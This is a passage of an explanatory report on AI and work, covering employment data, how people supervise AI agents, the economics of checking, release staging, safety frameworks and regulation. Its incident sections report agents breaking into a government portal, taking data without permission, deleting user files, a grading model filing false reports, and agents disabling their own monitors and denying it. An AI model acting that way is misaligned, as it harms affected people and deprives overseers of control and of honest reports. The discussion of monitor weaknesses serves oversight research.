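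Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found nothing similar in Denmark. Using official records, they estimated that AI had no effect on earnings or working hours two years after adoption, and they could rule out effects larger than 2%. Esposito and Zhang, in their own analysis of American workplaces through the first quarter of 2026, also found no clear difference between industries more and less exposed to language models.

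Both sets of results could be right. If 3% of all workers were young people in the most exposed occupations, and their number fell by 16%, total employment would fall by less than half a percent, which is too little to stand out in figures for whole industries. A study of people's pay and hours could also miss employers who keep their staff but stop hiring graduates. However, interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before the decline began, and hit technology companies hard. Those companies employ many young people in exposed jobs, so AI may not explain the whole gap.

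Few firms say that AI has led them to cut staff. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the share at 2% in the United States, and the ONS found 6% among British businesses that use AI to improve their operations. Cuts have been less common than forecast. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and about half as many now report that it did. This year, 39% expect AI to shrink their workforce.

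Shallow use may be one reason for the small effects. The American firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in it were also more likely to have reduced employment because of it. Esposito and Zhang calculate that if AI's efficiency gains had arrived all at once, hours of paid work would have dropped by 4.6%, which the payroll data rule out. If the gains spread over seven years, the drop never exceeds about 0.25%. Payroll figures can't yet distinguish a drop that small from no effect, so hiring of young people in exposed jobs is the better place to look for an early sign.

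## How is AI supervised at work, and can people keep up?

Most organisations that use AI agents still keep a person involved, but that person often approves the agent's actions without really checking them. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a 2026 survey of 1,100 developers and other technology workers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The share using agents at work rose from 31% to 59% in a year. Yet 63% rarely or never let an agent finish a task without human intervention, and 60% said their agents could not make system changes without approval.

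Those answers describe the rules people work under. Programming is a useful place to study how carefully people follow them, because the companies that sell agents can record what users approve, refuse and interrupt.

### What programmers let an agent do

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026 its default setting was prior approval, though users could switch on automatic approval instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. New users chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions behind them chose it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work Claude does between receiving an instruction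 and stopping.)

Experienced users trust the agent more but also interrupt it more, because they have moved from approving each action in advance to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. Users who approve actions in advance can refuse any they dislike, but under automatic approval they can stop an action only by interrupting, so more of experienced users' objections count as interruptions.

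A rough calculation tests whether this switch could explain the whole increase. Suppose users interrupt a% of turns under prior approval and b% under automatic approval, whatever their experience, and that all sessions have the same number of turns. Then

0.8a + 0.2b = 5 (new users)

0.6a + 0.4b = 9 (experienced users)

which gives a = 1 and b = 21. Users would have to interrupt 21 times as often under automatic approval. That is possible, but such a large difference suggests that experienced users also interrupt more within each mode. Anthropic thinks they may have learned to recognise when Claude is going wrong.

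Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In 32% of all interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users' higher interruption rate is good evidence that they are still paying some attention, but not that they stop the actions that matter most.

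Anthropic also looked at businesses that connect Claude to their own software. About 73% of Claude's individual actions, such as running a program or sending a message, appeared to involve a person in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone checked the finished work later.

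On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. This helps only when the agent recognises that it is unsure.

### The deployment gap

Anthropic concluded that Claude could handle more autonomy than people gave it. The company calls this a "deployment overhang", another name for the deployment gap.

The longest turns became longer between October 2025 and January 2026. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were also giving existing models more to do. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

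Anthropic also compared these turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But as Anthropic acknowledges, the five hours is how long a person would need, while the 45 minutes is how long Claude ran. Claude might do five hours of human work in 45 minutes. Some of the gap is also justified caution, because Claude would fail half the time on tasks of that length.

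Better evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But these users are unusually skilled with the product. Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argue that AI can do more than people ask of it, The Decoder notes, but all three companies profit when people ask AI to do more.

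A supplier can also narrow the gap by changing a default. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting most new Claude Code sessions for individuals and teams in "auto mode", in which an automated check allows apparently safe actions and blocks risky ones (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October the company said it would extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps. A user who never opens the settings has therefore gone from approving each action to approving very few. From now on, a rise in automatic approval will be weaker evidence that users trust the agent more.

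### Are firms becoming more cautious?

Two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat suggest the opposite. They asked whether firms let agents change live systems based only on automated tests, without human review. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at firms with autonomous agents said their firm already allowed this for some changes or was preparing to within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the figure was 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

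The August survey had 140 respondents, but 16% of them worked at firms without autonomous agents. The 56% figure therefore comes from about 118 people and has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points. If the July group was about as large, the 95% confidence interval for the 19-point fall is about 7 to 31 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

A more serious problem is that different people answered each time, and they had chosen to take part. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys. Firms seldom adopt software that fast, so the August group probably differed from the July group in ways unrelated to any change of mind. Plumb points out that support also fell among people with the final say on buying AI, from 88% to 61%. A different mix of job titles therefore probably didn't cause the drop, but a different mix of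 firms could have.

The headline figures also combine practice with plans. Among respondents at firms with agents, 32% said in August that their firm already allowed unreviewed changes, and 24% said it was working towards this. A firm that drops such a plan lowers the headline figure without supervising its agents any more closely.

Firms have a reason to be careful. Among respondents whose firms test AI before deployment, 61% said that in the past year at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers.

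Firms could be tightening their rules while programmers loosen theirs. A firm's rule about live systems protects its customers, whereas a programmer who turns off approvals is often risking only their own files. But a firm that requires human approval still depends on the approver doing the job well.

### How much is an approval worth?

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. The company attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people who face constant requests stop paying attention to them.

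As with the insurer's clerk, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude showed them for whole tasks. But about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

Anthropic then tested people's attention directly. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission request. (Approving it had no effect.) The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals imply the following breakdown:

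| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding human approval to the automated check would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were less likely to catch a command if the software had missed it. They caught six of the 116 commands it missed, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's.

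The testers had little to lose and were working on code that wasn't theirs, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer auto mode, since it lets customers run Claude for longer. Among the business customers Anthropic studied, those using auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes.

Data from real sessions point in the same direction but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

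The automated check looked weaker in an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes. The software seems to be better than an inattentive person, but that doesn't mean it is better than an attentive one.

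### Why attention fails

In "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because people are unreliable, and then ask those same people to watch the machine. Even a motivated person can't concentrate for long on a screen where almost nothing happens. Operators also lose skills that they no longer practise, yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when they need those skills most. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most reliable systems, whose operators rarely have to act, might need the greatest investment in training.

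She also saw a limit that training can't remove. If a computer makes decisions because it can handle more information than a person, or handle it faster, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. OpenBrain's staff end up in this position in *AI 2027*.

People can also rely too much on automated advice. In "Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?" (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some volunteers in a simulated flying task a computer aid that was usually right. Those volunteers missed problems that the aid didn't point out, and followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. The radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues tested, by contrast, gave AI too little weight. But a radiologist has to reach a diagnosis anyway, whereas a programmer can approve a permission request with one keystroke.

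The number of decisions makes this worse. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds checking each one, the checking would take eight hours and twenty minutes without a break. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 30 seconds each, the reviewer would reach 50 requests after 25 minutes, with 95% of the day's actions still to check.

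### When does checking pay?

Even a reviewer who never tired would eventually cost more than they saved. Suppose each check costs v, errors occur at rate e, a check catches an error with probability d, and an uncaught error costs L. The average check prevents a loss of e × d × L, so it pays for itself when

e × d × L > v, or equivalently e > v / (d × L)

If v is $5 (five minutes of work at $60 an hour), d is 0.8 and L is $1,000, checking costs more than it saves when the error rate is below 5 / 800 = 0.625%, or one error in 160 actions.

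If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong, a firm that checks nothing loses $5,000 a day to five errors. If the firm checks every action, it spends $5,000 on checking, catches four of the five errors on average and loses $1,000 on the fifth, for a total of $6,000. The firm saves $1,000 a day by not checking, even though it catches none of the errors.

The threshold depends heavily on the other numbers:

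| Case | v | d | Loss to the firm | Checking stops paying below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | $5 | 0.8 | $1,000 | 1 error in 160 |
| Reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers | $5 | 0.136 | $1,000 | 1 in 27 |
| Careful reviewer, but customers bear 80% of the loss | $5 | 0.8 | $200 | 1 in 32 |
| Careful reviewer, very expensive errors | $5 | 0.8 | $100,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Automated check costing one cent | $0.01 | 0.8 | $1,000 | 1 in 80,000 |

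Checking becomes less valuable as an agent improves, because errors are rarer and reviewers who hardly ever see one probably become more likely to miss the ones that remain. A firm could therefore stop checking sooner than the first row suggests.

The customers' share of the loss matters most to society. If one action in 100 goes wrong, checking is worthwhile when everyone's losses count, but not for a firm that bears only a fifth of them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy around this problem in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that computing power keeps making automation cheaper, while the cost of verifying the work falls much more slowly because it depends on human time. AI spread first where people could check the result in seconds, as with chat, images and short code. As agents take on longer tasks, more of their work becomes cheap to produce but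 too expensive to check. Firms then have an incentive to use that work unchecked, while other people bear much of the risk.

Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. Junior staff learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work, which firms automate first, and senior staff turn their expertise into data for training their replacements. The evidence on young workers' jobs conflicts, so it is too early to say whether junior staff have begun to lose this training.

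The theory depends on verification staying expensive, and this assumption is its weakest point. Firms have several ways to make verification cheaper or errors less costly.

### Ways to supervise more work with fewer people

The simplest method is to check a random sample. The formula stays the same, because each check still costs v and prevents an average loss of e × d × L. If checking everything costs more than the losses it prevents, so does checking a random 2%. Sampling can still be worthwhile because a firm that never checks doesn't know its error rate. If a software update raises an agent's error rate from 0.5% to 2%, the rate crosses the threshold in the first row of the table, and a firm that never checks could miss the change.

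Choosing which actions to check changes the calculation. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 daily actions are unusual and contain half of the five errors. Checking those 50 costs $250 and prevents an average loss of $2,000. Checking the other 950 would cost $4,750 and prevent another $2,000 in losses on average. Reviewing a plan before the work begins has a similar advantage because one decision covers many actions. Claude Code's users also evidently take plans more seriously than single commands.

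AI can do much of the checking. According to AiNews, OpenAI uses a model to review its agents' interactions, give each one a severity level within 30 minutes of its completion, and alert human investigators to suspicious ones. Anthropic's auto mode checks actions before they happen. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, 1,000 harmless actions would produce four false alarms. At 30 seconds per action, a person could review those four in two minutes, while reviewing all 1,000 would take more than eight hours.

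Catalini and colleagues warn that this shortcut creates false confidence, because AI systems tend to share blind spots. If two checks each catch 89% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 1.2% of errors get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 11% get past both, and the second check adds nothing. A firm can test for this by planting known errors, as Anthropic did, although it can only plant the kinds it has thought of. Apollo Research, a safety company, devised simulated attacks to help Anthropic with such tests. After Anthropic strengthened its check, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

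Liability can narrow the gap between private and social cost. In the example where customers bear 80% of the loss, making the firm pay for all of it would lower the threshold from one error in 32 to one in 160. Catalini and colleagues also expect insurers to charge for the risk, which would reward firms that can show their agents are reliable. But liability works only if the victim can trace the harm to the agent and the firm can afford to pay.

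Firms can also limit agents to reversible actions, which reduces L. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its business customers' agents took were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, 1,000 actions a day would include eight irreversible ones, which a person could check in four minutes.

This is probably the most promising use of prior approval, but it requires the firm to know in advance which actions it can undo. Deleting a file, for example, is reversible only if somebody kept a copy. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a July 2026 incident record from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, cites press reports that an OpenAI model had deleted users' files and entire working databases without their consent.

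### The incidents at OpenAI

Few organisations have more resources for monitoring AI agents than OpenAI, yet it took months to discover some of its own agents' misbehaviour. After its agents hacked another company in July, OpenAI began publishing reports of similar cases. It had listed 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). It had added four of these that week, all from June, and had learned of three of the four only in August or September.

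The best documented case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent broke into a government statistics portal and retrieved data that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, in Australian time:

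| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the security weakness | 88 |

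Australia's prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*, 2026).

Other cases show the risk of using AI to check AI. An agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. According to Forlini, the model that graded the agent's work did not always flag this and marked some of the responses correct. In an October case, a grading model tried to submit false reports of its findings.

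In at least two cases, an agent's written reasoning questioned whether it had permission or was acting ethically, but the agent carried on. This weakens the case for relying on agents to stop and ask.

On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases from earlier that month, in which agents doing routine coding jobs inside the company weakened or disabled the systems that monitored them. One of the agents then denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The agents may have followed their instructions too eagerly, or they may have had a tendency to avoid monitoring. In either case, monitoring with intervention fails if the agent can change the monitor, so the monitor has to be outside the agent's control.

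Many of these incidents happened while OpenAI was training or testing models, so they are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary workplaces. The true rate may also be higher than nineteen in billions of runs, because the count includes only cases that OpenAI found and chose to publish. OpenAI says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and now monitors all of that activity for misbehaviour.

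### Is AI becoming harder to monitor?

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests frontier models before their release. Among other things, it examines how monitorable they are, meaning how likely a monitor is to catch a model doing something undesirable. In May 2026, the institute warned that several foundations of AI oversight could erode as models improved. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

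OpenAI has found something similar. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of misbehaviour. In OpenAI's tests of its Astra model, this reasoning revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour than before, Fortune (2026) reported in September.

This matters most for AI-assisted checking, which is otherwise the cheapest reply to Catalini and colleagues. If the share of errors that an automated check catches fell from 89% to 60%, it would miss nearly four times as many. At one cent a check, the firm would still save money by running it, so the low cost would not show that the check had become less effective.

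The institute's findings come from tests of frontier models, not a survey of workplaces. A decline in some properties doesn't mean that monitoring has stopped working, because a monitor can still examine an agent's actions even when the agent's reasoning reveals little. But many monitoring techniques are new and researchers don't understand their limits well, according to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026).

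The institute has had to strengthen its own supervision too. In August it disclosed that during a cybersecurity test, some of its agents had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened control of internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October.

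## Who decides when an AI system may do more?

The company that builds a frontier model usually decides when to release it, who gets it and which safeguards come with it. Customers then decide what the model may do inside their organisations. The law mostly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It seldom requires them to wait for permission, whereas California does require this of driverless taxi companies.

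### Releasing GPT-2 in steps

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe how OpenAI released the rest in stages. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

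The gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study each version of GPT-2 before it released a larger one. It arranged for four outside organisations to study the model, and its own staff watched public forums for signs of misuse. The staff found people discussing misuse, but few who seemed able to carry it out. However, the forums provided little evidence about governments and other well-resourced groups, which were the most capable of misusing the model and which OpenAI admitted it could not easily observe.

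Students at two universities also reproduced GPT-2 independently. One student decided not to publish his version, but the group at the other university released theirs, partly to show that reproducing the model was possible. OpenAI could only delay wide access to such a model.

OpenAI also could not have reversed a stage of its release, because anyone could download each version and keep it. Stability AI tried to avoid this problem in 2022 by offering its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before releasing the model's weights (its parameters). According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later. A company that keeps its weights secure can still withdraw a model or restrict who uses it.

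OpenAI later made a broader argument for releasing models step by step. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and write regulations. Solaiman and colleagues had already hoped that the public would use the nine months to become more sceptical of what it read. Altman treated the public's need for time to adjust as a reason to release models, whereas in 2019 it had been a reason to hold one back.

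The main objection is that each release also increases competition. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google announced a rival within ten weeks. Smaller steps may then come closer together, giving society no more time to adapt overall. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks a leading company can make up for this by starting a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence also makes others pursue it, and that a company can set a good example from second place.

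In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies shared this worry, writing that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Altman's argument works only if companies decide how long to wait between releases based on what people have learned from the last one, but competition may lead them to follow a rival's launch date instead.

### Claude Mythos Preview

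In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools.

The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that Mythos' ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. If other developers stayed on the trend, they would have caught up by about November, so the restriction could give defenders extra months but not years.

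On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had decided that it could now separate enough of the dangerous requests from the ordinary ones, though it had not concluded that such models were harmless.

By the end of November, Anthropic had become less confident in that approach. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

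Anthropic itself made each of these decisions, including which organisations to trust and whether two months of restricted use was enough. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Outside testers might otherwise soften their criticism for fear of losing that access.

Customers can add their own stages, but a supplier can disrupt them by replacing the model. Suppose the insurer from the first section wants 3,000 correct payments in a row before it trusts its agent with small claims, and the agent handles 50 a day. The trial takes 60 working days, or 12 weeks. If the supplier replaces the model every five months and the insurer starts again each time, testing takes up more than half of the time each model is available.

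### Tying safeguards to capabilities

Company safety frameworks replace a release timetable with a conditional rule. The company defines a dangerous capability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and the safeguard that capability would require. It then tests the model for the capability during development. If the model has the capability, or comes too close for the company to rule it out, the company must add the safeguard before going further.

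In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help people trying to make such weapons. The company added filters to block dangerous conversations and tightened security around the model's weights. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

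The company that writes these rules also chooses the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the framework, so the rules depend on its willingness to keep them. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so competition can weaken the framework when it is needed.

But rigid rules cause a different problem. In a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that a fixed list of requirements would probably direct 95% of a company's compliance work at things that turn out to matter little, while missing some of the biggest risks. He said Anthropic had seen this happen several times with its own framework.

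### The training delay and the 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay (*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days.

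*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026), an analysis from the AI Futures Project, estimates how much time these measures would add. Its median estimate for the training delay is only two to three days. The waiting periods would add more, assuming they apply to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how long such a wait would delay superintelligence.

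| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The training delay gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues. A waiting period slows research each time a new model appears, but researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer inadequate and assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude remain before a critical point. Six full waits would total 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate.

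Amodei had set a much higher target in September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down enough to gain "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Even a 60-day wait would gain only about a sixth of a year.

These estimates all depend on one model of AI progress, under which the research speed-up that METR reported in November had been very unlikely. Lifland also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay. The delay is meant for security work, so the number of days it postpones dangerous AI is a poor measure of its value. It gives Anthropic six more weeks to prepare its security before the weights exist and can be stolen, whether or not the rest of its research slows.

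Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of training and would use its computers for the next stage of work on those models. Anthropic has begun to admit evaluators with employee-like access, who could in principle answer that question.

### Limits that companies agree on

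A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to those that don't. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. OpenAI argues that even AI that shares human aims needs a limit, because something "vastly beyond our understanding" may also be beyond human control (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

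A shared limit needs a shared measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

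A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, the same as a random guess among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the agreed limit would be a minimum perplexity.

Perplexity is easy to calculate, but Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A company could then make its agents much better at hacking without making them better at predicting text.

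The only existing agreement among the companies sets no limit on capability. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, who said they "have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports.

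The accord originally had no deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies have now agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027. They have set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so an auditor hired on time could still be working when the company releases its next model.

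### Publishing a plan and needing permission

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets rules for human supervision of "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether someone can afford a loan. Developers must design these systems so that the people supervising them can understand their limits, guard against relying too much on their advice, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign supervision to people with the training and authority to do it.

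The Act generally leaves the form of supervision open, so monitoring a system and intervening when necessary can be enough. It is stricter about identifying people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such a match until two people have separately confirmed it. The high-risk rules would probably not apply to the household claims agent in the first section, because their insurance category covers only life and health policies.

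The EU has postponed the start of these rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Most developers of stand-alone systems will then assess their own compliance instead of asking an official for approval.

American states have focused on the companies that build frontier models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe these companies' main duties.

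| State law | Takes effect | Main requirements for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

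None of the three requires a developer to get a state's approval before releasing a model. Baum and Laux test human supervision by considering what happens if the person does nothing. If California's officials do nothing about a new frontier model, the company can release it, whereas driverless taxis stay off the road until officials act on the permit application.

Publishing a safety plan still constrains a company somewhat, because it can't quietly drop safeguards it has described in public, and regulators can penalise it for breaking the plan. But a company may satisfy the law by following a weak plan. Illinois's annual audits should make false claims harder to sustain, though a company may make several releases between audits.

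Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make developers restrict or withdraw the most capable general-purpose AI models, though developers still don't need its permission to release them.

### Drug trials and aircraft certification

People who want a permission system for AI usually cite medicines or aircraft. Amodei's June essay mentions both, along with cars, but his main model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

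Drug trials are a closer match to staged deployment. After laboratory and animal tests, a company typically tries a drug on 20 to 100 people to find a safe dose, then on up to several hundred patients, and finally on 300 to 3,000 to see whether it works and what harm it does. The FDA can stop a trial before or during any phase and refuse to approve the drug at the end. Amodei says this process usually takes seven to eight years.

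Even the largest of these trials can miss rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of seeing no such injury (0.9999 to the power 3,000). Companies therefore have to keep reporting side effects after approval, and the FDA can add warnings or withdraw the drug.

Aircraft certification starts from the design. The manufacturer shows through calculations, ground tests and flights that the aircraft meets detailed safety standards. Without a certificate from the FAA, it can't sell the aircraft for ordinary use. Certifying a new type usually takes five to nine years. After certification, the FAA can order repairs or ground every aircraft of that type.

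The Boeing 737 MAX shows why that last power matters. The FAA certified it in 2017 as a new version of an older aircraft and left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Boeing had added software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. After two crashes killed 346 people, the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months, starting in March 2019. AI regulators would face both weaknesses behind this failure, since developers know their models best and often present a new model as an update.

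| | New drug | New aircraft | Frontier model, under Amodei's June proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is tested | Safety and benefit for a particular use | Whether the design meets safety standards | Hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three |
| Who can refuse | The FDA | The FAA | The government, after a qualified third party's assessment |
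| Time needed | 7–8 years | 5–9 years | No fixed period |
| After approval | Reports of side effects, new warnings, withdrawal | Inspections, compulsory repairs, grounding | Prompt incident reports, possible reversal of the release |

Neither timetable suits a product that changes every few months. If a developer released a new model every five months, it would produce about 17 during a seven-year review. Regulators have quicker ways to deal with changes. The FAA can concentrate on the parts of an aircraft that are new, and the FDA lets makers of AI medical devices get some planned updates approved in advance. But retraining can alter a model's behaviour in areas its developer didn't mean to change, so a regulator can't safely assume the model otherwise behaves as it did before.

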